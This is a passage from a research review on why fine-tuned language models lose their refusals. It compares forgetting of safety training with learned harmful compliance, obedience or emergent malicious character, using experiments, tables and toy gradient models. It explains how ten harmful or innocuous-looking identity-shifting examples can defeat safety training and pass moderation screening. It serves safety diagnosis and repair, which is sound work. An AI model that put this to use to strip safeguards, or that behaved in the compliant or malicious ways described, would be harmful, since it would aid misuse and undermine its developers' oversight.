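# Losing refusals versus learning harmful compliance in fine-tuned language models

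## Two explanations of why fine-tuned models stop refusing

Companies that offer large language models as assistants usually train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. When someone trains a finished model further, for example to improve its legal answers or its code, it often begins to answer requests that it used to decline. This can happen even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. There are two broad explanations. The passive one is that the model forgot its refusals while learning something else. The active one is that it learned something that works against them, whether to comply, to obey, or to act as a different character.

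### How a model comes to refuse, and to stop

Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, which takes weeks or months of computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. This produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Further training turns it into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest.

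Safety training is part of this later work, and in its simplest form it means training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that a model learns from such pairs to react to cues in the wording, some of which are harmless in themselves. Reacting to these harmless cues is one source of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured over-refusal with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Since over-refusal and proper refusal come from the same training, one would expect them to fade together if that training simply wears off.

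Researchers mostly keep the bare word "fine-tuning" for what happens next: a customer, a company or a hobbyist takes the finished chat model and trains it on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give the usual objective, which amounts to choosing the change in weights that makes the supplied answers as probable as possible:

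$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p\,(a_i \mid x_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the chat model's weights and Δθ is the change in them. Each of the *m* examples consists of a request *x*, including any standing instructions that precede it, and an answer *a*; *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The formula rewards the model for keeping its refusals only if some of the answers are refusals.

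Qi and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affected safety by giving each model 330 harmful requests across 11 categories of forbidden use. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and they reported the share of responses graded 5. This is one version of the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Many papers call this rate the attack success rate. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Training on harmful examples raised it much further, and a handful of examples was enough.

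### What the two readings claim

The passive reading borrows the idea of catastrophic forgetting from older research on neural networks. A network trained on a new task can lose an earlier ability because the weights that supported it shift to suit the new task. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to refusals, treating safety training as the first task and the user's fine-tuning as the second. The paper calls the model θ_safe after safety training and θ* after fine-tuning, and uses a loss, L_safe, to measure how badly each does on the safety examples. The provider wants L_safe(θ*) to stay close to L_safe(θ_safe), but ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the user's data, so L_safe can rise.

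As a claim about the model, loss of refusals means that fine-tuning weakened what safety training had added and taught the model nothing about harmful requests. Pham and colleagues assume this and call the phenomenon "catastrophic forgetting". Qi and colleagues more tentatively suggested forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless as possible causes when the fine-tuning data is harmless.

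The caution seems right, because a rise in L_safe means only that the expected refusals have become less probable. L_safe would rise in the same way if the model had forgotten nothing and had learned to override its refusals, so calling the result "forgetting" on that evidence describes the symptom without establishing its cause.

The active explanation is learned compliance, in which fine-tuning teaches the model a new disposition that extends to harmful requests. The mechanism that produced the old refusals may still be present but outweighed by this new disposition. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that even harmless data can teach a model to comply where it used to refuse, and that this change can carry over to harmful requests. So the absence of harmful examples in the training data does not by itself show that the model forgot how to refuse.

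"Learned compliance" can mean at least three things, which call for different tests.

The narrowest behaviour the model could learn is answering harmful requests. In the training data, harmful requests receive full answers. The model generalises from these examples to other harmful requests, and nothing else about it needs to change.

A model can also learn to obey as a general rule. Qi and colleagues produced this with identity-shifting fine-tuning, which uses only harmless requests and trains the model to present itself as an obedient agent. Since this training includes no answers to harmful requests, the model's compliance with them would follow from something it learned about instructions in general.

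In the broadest sense, learning harmful compliance means adopting a harmful character. The evidence comes from narrow harmful fine-tuning, which trains a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Surprisingly, the model then starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this as the model acquiring character-level dispositions, and contrasts it with failures in which a model loses competence or knowledge.

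An OpenAI experiment shows that lacking refusals is different from having a harmful character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, whose developers had filtered refusals out of its training data and then rewarded it for answering every query. On 44 questions designed to bring out malice, this model scored 7% for misalignment. Its bad answers fell in a few narrow areas, so it was not generally malicious. After the researchers fine-tuned it on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as ordinary GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning. Forgetting safety training cannot explain that change, because the helpful-only model had never received any.

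It is less clear whether "character" is the right word. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that narrow harmful training switches a model to an evil persona. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they used the model's internal activations from before the harmful training to measure how far each test question was from the training data. After the training, more distant questions tended to get less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only prompted to play an evil persona did not show this pattern. If they are right, a "harmful character" appears unevenly across subjects, and a few good answers on subjects far from the training data are weak evidence that a model does not have one.

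### What each reading predicts

The table lists what we would expect to see if each explanation, by itself, fully accounted for the loss of refusals. These are inferences from the definitions, and some are much firmer than others.

| Observation | Loss of refusals | Learned to answer harmful requests | Learned to obey | Learned a harmful character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on harmful and borderline requests | Patchy compliance, with some refusals surviving; over-refusal falls as well | Ready compliance, also on kinds of harm absent from the training data | Compliance with almost any instruction, perhaps most of all when a prompt recalls the trained role | Harm in answers to harmless questions; open requests for harm may still meet refusals |
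| Internal recognition of harm | At least as good as in the base model | Intact, or weaker if training blurred the distinction | Intact, but without its former effect on the answer | Probably intact |
| Resemblance to the base model | Closer to the base model on harmful requests | Unlike both the base model and the chat model on harmful requests | Unlike both in its response to instructions generally | Unlike both on many subjects |
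| Speed of recovery | Fast, if traces of safety training remain | Slower, or fast with easy relapse | Refusals may return while the general deference stays | Refusals may return while the bad advice continues |
| Effects beyond refusal | Only on other habits from safety training, such as adding warnings | Few | More deference, and a changed description of itself | Malicious or reckless answers on unrelated subjects |

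A model's internal recognition of harm is limited evidence for choosing between the two explanations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on their internal judgement of what is harmful. This result fits a model that has learned to comply with requests it recognises as harmful, but it may also fit one that has only lost its refusals, because a base model may already distinguish harmful from harmless text, having read a great deal of both. Recognition worse than the base model's would better distinguish the explanations, since the loss of safety training alone does not predict it.

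The row on the base model also needs a qualification. Forgetting can mean that the model returns to its earlier state, or that new training damages the weights refusals depended on without restoring that state. Such damage is still a passive loss of refusals, but the resulting model may not resemble its base model.

If the forgetting was spurious, meaning that the model kept the knowledge and only its behaviour changed, we would expect it to recover quickly. But a model that has learned something harmful can also recover quickly, because learned dispositions can be shallow. In the OpenAI experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had produced.

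### Why the compliance rate cannot decide

All of these conditions can produce the same harmful compliance rate. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, once on explicitly harmful examples and once on identity-shifting data. Both versions' harmfulness scores rose from about 1 to about 4.5 out of 5. To compare the two internally, the researchers chose snapshots with closely matched scores. They used a probe, a simple classifier that tests what information a model's activations carry, to measure how well each layer separated harmful from harmless requests. The separation stayed close to the original model's in the version trained on identity-shifting data, but it dropped sharply after the 19th layer in the version trained on explicitly harmful examples.

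Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found different internal effects in models fine-tuned on explicitly harmful data. Their three models complied with about 97 to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests, but probes on the late layers could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The compliance rates alone did not reveal that this distinction remained. Differences in method may partly explain the disagreement. Leong and colleagues built their probe on the original model and applied it to the altered ones, so a signal that had only changed form could look lost. Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, which shows that the information is present but, as they note, does not prove that the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

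Papers also count compliance differently. Qi and colleagues count only answers that receive the worst grade for harm. Others count every response that lacks a stock refusal phrase. Under that measure, a model that rambles, as a base model might when asked a question, counts as compliant even though it has helped no one. This can make a model that has lost its refusals look like one that has learned to assist with harm.

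The distinction matters most to someone choosing a repair. If refusals were lost, the obvious repair is to restore them. One way is replay, which mixes examples from earlier training, here refusals of harmful requests, into the new training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes another, based on the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations whose strength affects how likely the model is to refuse. The method takes this direction from the model before fine-tuning and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights.

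If the model has instead acquired a harmful character, restoring refusals might reduce its harmful compliance rate to almost nothing, and it might pass its safety test yet still give dangerous advice to a user with an innocent medical question. A generally obedient model could likewise still defer to users in situations the new refusals don't cover. Adding ever more refusals also has a drawback, since Pham and colleagues found that too many safety examples made models reject harmless queries.

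### Mixtures

A model can stop refusing for both reasons at once. Alssum and colleagues, who favour forgetting as the explanation, accept that when a user's data include harmful samples, the model also faces examples that conflict with its safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracks the internal structure behind refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during training on ten harmful examples. It finds that the updates actively modify this structure and concludes that the safety loss is "not adequately explained as generic catastrophic forgetting alone", which leaves room for forgetting as a partial cause.

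Comparing the fine-tuned model with one that never had safety training gives a rough bound on how much of the change each process accounts for. Suppose a chat model fulfils 2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 90% after, while a comparison model that follows instructions equally well but had no safety training fulfils 45%. Losing all its safety training would explain at most 43 points of the chat model's rise, and the other 45 would have to come from something it learned. If the fine-tuned model instead fulfilled only 40%, the comparison would not show which process was responsible, because either forgetting or a weakly learned habit of complying could explain the whole rise.

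The bound depends heavily on the comparison model. A raw base model would often be a poor choice, because it may fail to fulfil harmful requests only because it is bad at following any request. A single overall figure can also hide differences between subjects. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals unevenly, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the more vulnerable categories. The balance between forgetting refusals and learning harmful compliance may well differ by type of request too.

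## What the training data can and cannot show

A diagnosis usually starts with the fine-tuning data, because the data limit what the model could have learned and are often easier to examine than the model itself. But the content of the data alone is not a reliable guide to whether a model has learned to comply with harmful requests or forgotten its refusals. The evidence better supports inferring learned compliance from training on answers to harmful requests than inferring forgotten refusals from training on harmless material.

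### Where the rule comes from

Most of this research goes back to Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned two chat models in 2023. They could change the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat directly, but they could train GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's paid service, where the only setting they controlled was the number of passes through the data. They gave each model their 330 harmful requests before and after training and used GPT-4 to judge the responses.

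The fine-tuning experiments used three kinds of data. The explicitly harmful data paired harmful requests with harmful answers, none of which overlapped with the test. The identity-shifting data were just ten hand-written conversations. The ordinary data were mainly Alpaca and a similar collection called Dolly. The table gives the harmful compliance rate before and after training.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
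|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. Qi and colleagues kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training, so the prompt alone cannot explain the rises.

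Ordinary data did the least damage, although there was far more of it. One pass through Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples, in batches of 128, took Llama-2 about 390 gradient steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. Training on the ten harmful examples took only five steps but raised the rate of harmful responses about three times as much. If the amount of training alone weakened refusals, we would expect the longer run to have done more harm.

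That comparison is not quite fair, because the short run used a higher learning rate, which makes each step larger. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) reports a cleaner one, in which Llama-2-7b-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 examples at a time with identical settings. Harmful examples produced a harmful compliance rate of 65.8%, and random examples from Alpaca produced 13.0%. The content of the data clearly matters, which is the best reason to think that models learn something from harmful data.

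### What five steps can teach

It is less clear what the training examples teach. Five gradient steps are almost certainly too few for a model to learn how to write malware or plan a fraud, so any knowledge of these subjects in the fine-tuned Llama-2 must predate the fine-tuning. But five steps may well be enough to make the model favour answering over refusing, since it could already do both. Qi and colleagues drew the related conclusion that safety training makes only relatively surface-level changes to a model. If so, "learned compliance" here is a change in which existing behaviour the model favours, without any new skill.

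However, the speed of the change does not rule out forgetting. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a chat model's weights without any training. As they increased the noise, the model stopped refusing while its score for following ordinary instructions was still declining slowly. Random noise contains no examples to learn from, so this must be a passive loss. The result needs some caution because most of their comparisons counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe. Still, it suggests that refusals can be more fragile than a chat model's other behaviors, and that a small, imprecise change to the weights could remove them.

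So a few harmful examples might both push a model towards answering and disturb whatever its refusals depend on. The gap between 65.8% and 13.0% suggests that the first effect is large, but does not rule out the second.

### Harmless conversations that teach obedience

Identity-shifting fine-tuning is the clearest exception to the rule. Llama-2 was fine-tuned separately on ten identity-shifting examples and ten harmful ones, with the same learning rate, batch size and, after five passes, number of steps. The identity-shifting examples produced the higher harmfulness rate, 72.1% against 50.0%, yet neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Someone who screened this dataset for harmful content would classify it as ordinary data and conclude that the model had forgotten its refusals. Catching such a case requires reading how the examples describe the model and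 its relation to the user.

GPT-3.5 Turbo became more compliant with more passes through the same ten examples. Its compliance rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. This rise looks like a model gradually taking up a role, although accumulating damage could produce a similar curve, and Llama-2's rate dipped slightly between five and ten passes.

The result may also be limited to prompts that resemble the training data. Qi and colleagues tested the identity-shifted models with the system prompt from training and phrased each request as in the training examples. The original models refused every request under the same conditions, so this cue alone was not enough to produce compliance. But the figures do not show how often the fine-tuned models would have complied without it. If most of the compliance disappeared without the cue, the models could hardly have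 forgotten how to refuse, since they would still be refusing other prompts.

Later results give some reason to take this seriously. Wang and colleagues trained three newer models on the identity-shifting data and found almost no effect. On 520 harmful requests, the average harm score stayed between 1.00 and 1.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, while training on explicitly harmful data raised it above 4.5. All the test requests used one fixed format, which may have left out the cue. The newer models may also have had better safety training, and Wang and colleagues used a lighter method of fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered.

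### Ordinary data

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes for the damage from ordinary data. One of them, the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, is closer to learning than it may sound. The versions of Alpaca and Dolly that they released leave out safety-related questions, so a model trained on them sees thousands of requests that all receive an answer, and it could learn to answer every request.

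He and colleagues found that the choice of harmless training examples mattered a great deal, though it should not matter much if ordinary fine-tuning only wore refusals away. They ranked the examples in Alpaca by how closely the model's internal response to them resembled its response to harmful examples. Fine-tuning on the top 100 took Llama-2 to 71.0%, slightly above the result for explicitly harmful data. With a related ranking, the bottom 100 took it to only 3.8%. Many of the most damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems.

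One explanation is that a harmless list of steps has the same form as many harmful answers, so a model that learns to produce the form will produce it for harmful requests too. That would be a shallow kind of learned compliance. But if harmful examples both encourage answering and disturb refusals, harmless examples that resemble them could do either, so the resemblance doesn't show which one happened. It is especially hard to see what arithmetic could teach about harmful requests beyond a habit of answering, yet *RefusalGuard* reports that training on grade-school maths substantially lowered the safety of two models, though less than harmful data did.

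In a newer experiment, reported in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random examples from Alpaca, which raised its harmful compliance rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training on the 100 examples that should conflict least with safety, according to a ranking based on He and colleagues' work, still raised the rate to 52.7%, and the least-conflicting examples under another ranking raised it to 66.7%. The learning rate, batch size and number of passes matched those of He and colleagues, so the difference from their 3.8% probably comes from the different model, test requests or judge. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of examples affects how much harmful compliance increases, but that almost any 100 examples will increase it.

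Guo and colleagues argue from internal measurements that compliance overrides a refusal signal that is still present, even though the preceding evidence might seem to favour forgetting. Their training also damaged much more than the model's refusals. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

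In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the effect of training from the effect of content. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, the model they were about to train. Training on its own answers reduced the model's safety far less than training on the original answers, and one pass through its own version of Dolly made it safer. This is evidence against the idea that all fine-tuning weakens refusals. Fraser and colleagues attribute the damage to training on material that is new to the model.

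Both explanations can account for that, though. The model's own answers are already probable under its current weights, so training on them should change the weights very little and cause little forgetting. They also contain no unfamiliar style or habit for the model to learn.

An ideal experiment would change only whether the training answers comply. Wang and colleagues attempted this by keeping a set of harmless instructions and replacing the answers with refusals. The resulting models did not comply with harmful requests, but they also refused 100% or 66.5% of harmless ones, so the team calls the result unresolved. A model that refuses nearly everything will refuse harmful requests whichever explanation is right.

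Skimming a large dataset of ordinary examples is not enough to rule out harmful answers. Wang and colleagues ran a moderation model over their ordinary Alpaca examples, and it flagged 0.6% of them. If that rate held across the whole collection, about 300 examples would be flagged. Some would be false alarms, and the surrounding harmless data might dilute the effect of the rest. But ten harmful examples were enough to greatly change a model's behaviour when it trained on nothing else, and Alssum and colleagues found that adding harmful samples to maths, sentiment or code data made the loss of safety worse.

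### The same data with different settings

The outcome of fine-tuning depends on the training settings as well as the dataset. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, first with standard settings and then with settings chosen to make training more stable. The more stable settings reduced the share of unsafe responses from 18.5% to 8.1% for Alpaca and from 16.0% to 4.6% for Dolly. They made the Alpaca model slightly less useful but did not reduce the Dolly model's usefulness. A third ordinary dataset, Orca, caused almost no loss of safety in the first place, with 0.19% unsafe responses after training on 50,000 examples.

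The method of training can matter even more. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When Guo and colleagues used it for the 100 random Alpaca examples, the harmful compliance rate was 2.4%, compared with 75.4% when they trained all the weights. Wang and colleagues also used LoRA, which may be why ordinary Alpaca barely affected their models. The protection is limited, however. With 5,000 examples, Guo and colleagues' LoRA-trained model reached 44.8%, and the maths training in *RefusalGuard* also used LoRA.

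Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that forgetting in general is also sensitive to training settings. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions and measured its average score on five other tests, two of them about safety. With one pair of settings, the average fell by 33 points. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it rose by half a point, and the model also learned the new task better. In contrast, Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found smaller batches riskier, but all three teams found that high learning rates did more damage.

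Chance also affects the results. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, the same small Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A small difference between two datasets is therefore weak evidence if each dataset was tested with only one run.

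A person diagnosing a model should ask for the learning rate, the training method and the number of steps as well as the data. If the original chat model is still available, it is also worth repeating the fine-tuning with a lower learning rate. If the new version performs the intended task equally well and still refuses harmful requests, learning the task did not require losing the refusals.

This does not show that the first version had merely forgotten its refusals, because learned compliance can be as sensitive to the training settings as forgetting is. Kim and colleagues obtained the same pattern with identity-shifting data, which are designed to teach obedience. Ten examples produced 45.8% unsafe responses under standard settings and none under the gentler ones, presumably because the model no longer took up the obedient role.

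Changes in the model's other abilities are more informative. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another open chat model, on questions from the American bar exam, the model's score on a test of refusing harmful prompts fell by 12 points. Its mathematics score fell by 19 points and its score for following precise instructions fell by 23, while its general knowledge was almost unchanged. Refusals declined along with performance on other tasks that required the model to write its own answers, and by less than some of them. The decline in refusals can be explained without assuming that the bar exam questions taught the model anything about harmful requests.

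The opposite pattern, in which a model loses refusals but keeps most of its general knowledge, is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues' LoRA-trained model complied with 44.8% of harmful requests after 5,000 examples, yet its MMLU score fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. We would expect this result if the model had learned to answer everything, but also if refusals are more fragile than general knowledge, as the experiment with random noise suggests.

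## Why gradient descent mixes forgetting with learning

Neither the data nor the settings separate the two explanations cleanly, partly because fine-tuning does not forget and learn in separate operations. It repeats one step many times. The step works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the new examples, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

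$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

Here η is the learning rate and L_new is the loss on the new data. The old refusals do not appear in this rule, either as something to keep or as something to remove. What happens to them follows from how the two losses depend on the same weights. To a first approximation, one step changes the loss on the safety examples by

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

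If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step strengthens the refusals. If the gradients are at right angles, the refusals don't change, and if the gradients conflict, the refusals weaken. So forgetting is a side effect of learning something else, and it depends on the direction of a step as well as its size. This may be why Joshi and colleagues could not use the distance the weights had moved to tell which of their runs would show catastrophic forgetting.

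Weight decay is a partial exception. Many training programs use it to shrink every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data, but it is usually weak. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model with decay too weak to shrink the weights by even half a percent in total, yet the model temporarily lost most of the older facts they were tracking. A larger model forgot in much the same way with no decay. Weight decay also pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so any pull back to the base model, which some researchers call elasticity, would also have to come from the gradients.

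### How teaching an answer weakens a refusal

A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose a training example teaches the word *y*. If gradient descent acted on the scores directly, one step would change the score *z* of each word *k* by

$$\Delta z_k=\eta\,(\mathbf 1[k=y]-p_k)$$

where *p* is the word's current probability and the bracket equals 1 for the taught word and 0 for all others. The taught word's score rises by η(1 − p), every other score falls in proportion to its current probability, and the changes add up to zero. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* makes the same point about probabilities: when one answer gains, the others together have to lose. If a chat model puts 98% of its probability on words that open a refusal, an example that answers the request must take nearly all of its gain from the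 refusal.

That covers a single prompt. The change reaches other prompts because they all use the same weights. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use an approximation for how training on prompt *x* with answer *y* changes the model's log-probabilities on another prompt *x′*:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

G is the model's error on the training example. K measures how much the scores on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and A keeps the probabilities on *x′* summing to one. A training example therefore has a large effect on another prompt when G and K are both large.

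Lu and colleagues studied this with refusal as the new behavior, training three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. The models learned to refuse harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary request about hurricanes reached about 10% during training. It would be odd to say that this model was forgetting how to talk about hurricanes, yet people do call it forgetting when compliance is the new behavior and spreads to harmful requests in the same way.

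### A toy model with two weights

The toy model below is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. The model refuses a request with probability

$$p=\operatorname{sigmoid}(b+w\,h),\qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *h* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The weight *b* is a general inclination to refuse, and *w* is the extra inclination that comes from recognising harm. The model starts with *b* = −4 and *w* = 8, so it refuses 98.2% of harmful requests and 1.8% of harmless ones.

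Suppose the model loses its refusals in one of three ways. The safety weight *w* might decay from 8 to 2. Training on answers to harmful requests might lower both *w* and *b* by 3. Or a general shift towards compliance might lower *b* by 6 and leave *w* unchanged. In each case, someone then tries a crude repair by adding 6 to *b*, which makes the model more inclined to refuse everything.

| What happened | *b*, *w* | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Refuses harmful after repair | Refuses harmless after repair |
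|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety weight decayed | −4, 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| Trained on harmful compliance | −7, 5 | 11.9% | 0.1% | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| General shift towards compliance | −10, 8 | 11.9% | 0.005% | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The harmful compliance rate is identical in all three cases, both before and after the repair. Before the repair, the refusal rates on harmless requests differ too little to be much use in telling the cases apart. In a test with 300 harmless requests, the decayed model would refuse about five and the other two would probably refuse none. After the repair, the difference is obvious, because the decayed model refuses almost everything while the model with the general shift returns exactly to its original behavior.

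So this repair completely reverses a learned tendency to comply but works worst on the passive decay. A quick and complete recovery here would therefore be evidence of learned compliance, although it is often taken as a sign that the model had only "forgotten" its refusals.

The ranking also depends on the repair. Training on refusals of harmful requests would raise both weights equally. Adding 3 to each would exactly restore the model trained on harmful compliance, because that training had lowered each by 3, but the decayed model would then refuse 26.9% of harmless requests.

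A fall in over-refusal is also poor evidence for either forgetting or learning, because over-refusal drops sharply in all three damaged versions of the toy model. The original model refuses a harmless but alarming request, assigned an *h* of 0.5, half the time. That rate falls to 4.7% in the decayed model, 1.1% in the model trained on harmful compliance and 0.2% in the model with the general shift.

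### Where the toy model fails

The loss for an example that answers a request is −log(1 − p), because 1 − p is the probability of not refusing. Its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=p,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=p\,h$$

For a harmful request, *h* is 1 and the two gradients are equal, so training on harmful compliance lowers both weights by the same amount. For a harmless request, the gradient for *w* is zero, so only *b* changes.

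But *b* hardly changes either. The original model already answers 98.2% of harmless requests, so a harmless example gives a gradient of only 0.018, about 55 times smaller than the 0.982 from a harmful one. A harmful example also lowers both of the weights that support refusal, so its effect on harmful requests is about 110 times as large. The gradient from harmless examples shrinks as *b* falls. At the same learning rate, harmless examples would need about 3,300 times as much training as harmful ones to reach the 11.9% refusal rate.

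Real models are far more sensitive than the toy model. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 100 ordinary examples were enough to make a chat model comply with most harmful requests. The toy model alone therefore does not explain the damage from ordinary data.

It leaves out everything a model learns from an example besides whether to answer. A chat model may already answer a harmless question and still have a large error on the new data because the supplied answer is shorter, starts differently, or uses another format. If the weights that control these features also affect refusals, reducing the error can damage refusals. This would fit Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers did much less damage.

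The toy model's gradients also never turn towards *w*, however long it trains on harmless examples. In a real network, the direction of the gradient changes as the weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, consider a case in which ordinary fine-tuning starts at right angles to the directions in weight space that matter for safety. If *g* is the initial gradient and *t* the training time, the weights move by approximately

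$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term does not affect safety, but the second comes from the change in the gradient and may point into the sensitive directions. Movement in those directions then grows with *t*², and the damage grows with the square of the movement, so the damage grows with *t*⁴. Doubling the length of a short training run would multiply the damage by 16, so a model could look safe for a while and then seem to fail suddenly.

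This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it explains real failures is weak. The result depends on the gradient turning towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure whether it does, because the calculation takes too much compute for large models. They ran an easier test of whether the final weight change overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was large for explicitly harmful data and for bad financial or medical advice, and smaller for ordinary data. But the overlap did not single out a set of ordinary examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones, although those examples did a lot of damage. It was also a poor predictor of the damage from LoRA.

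### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than refusals, but they show in unusual detail how one learning process can cause both a temporary and a lasting loss. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. Then they fine-tuned it only on facts about new people, whose hometowns, employers and other details came from the same lists as group B's.

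Recall of the facts about group A collapsed to 12%. It then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, although group A never reappeared in the training data. Finally it began a slow decline, which Palit and colleagues call erosion. When the new people's details came from both groups' lists, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

To explain this they built a much simpler model, in which each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and an answer. The key of fact *i* is

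$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All facts share the part μ, the part *e* is specific to each fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A weight matrix W₁ turns the key into a hidden state, h = W₁k. This *h* is a list of numbers and is unrelated to the *h* in the toy model. A normalization step rescales every hidden state to the same length, and a second matrix converts the result into probabilities for 32 possible answers. Group A's answers are in one half of these 32, and the answers for group B and the new facts are in the other half.

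Training on *n* new facts changes W₁, and that moves the hidden state of every old fact *a*:

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b\;\approx\;-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here δ_b is the gradient of the loss at the hidden state of new fact *b*, and δ̄ is its average over all the new facts. The approximation holds because the specific parts of different keys are nearly at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about α. As a result, all the old hidden states move in the same direction.

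This common shift happens quickly because whatever the new facts have in common affects every hidden state with weight α, while the error of a single new fact affects its own hidden state with weight 1/n. With α = 0.5 and n = 128 new facts, the common part has 64 times the weight. The model therefore learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns the answers themselves.

The model then ranks answers from the other half above the correct answers about group A. At its lowest point, the simple model recalled 17% of the facts about group A. But for 93% of them, it still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in group A's half, so most of the information had survived. When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states moved together almost as far, but the push towards either half was ten times weaker and recall did not collapse. Moving the old hidden states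 together therefore did not hide the old facts unless the new data also favoured different answers.

The recovery depends on normalization. Palit and colleagues describe the size of the common shift, *s*, with the equation

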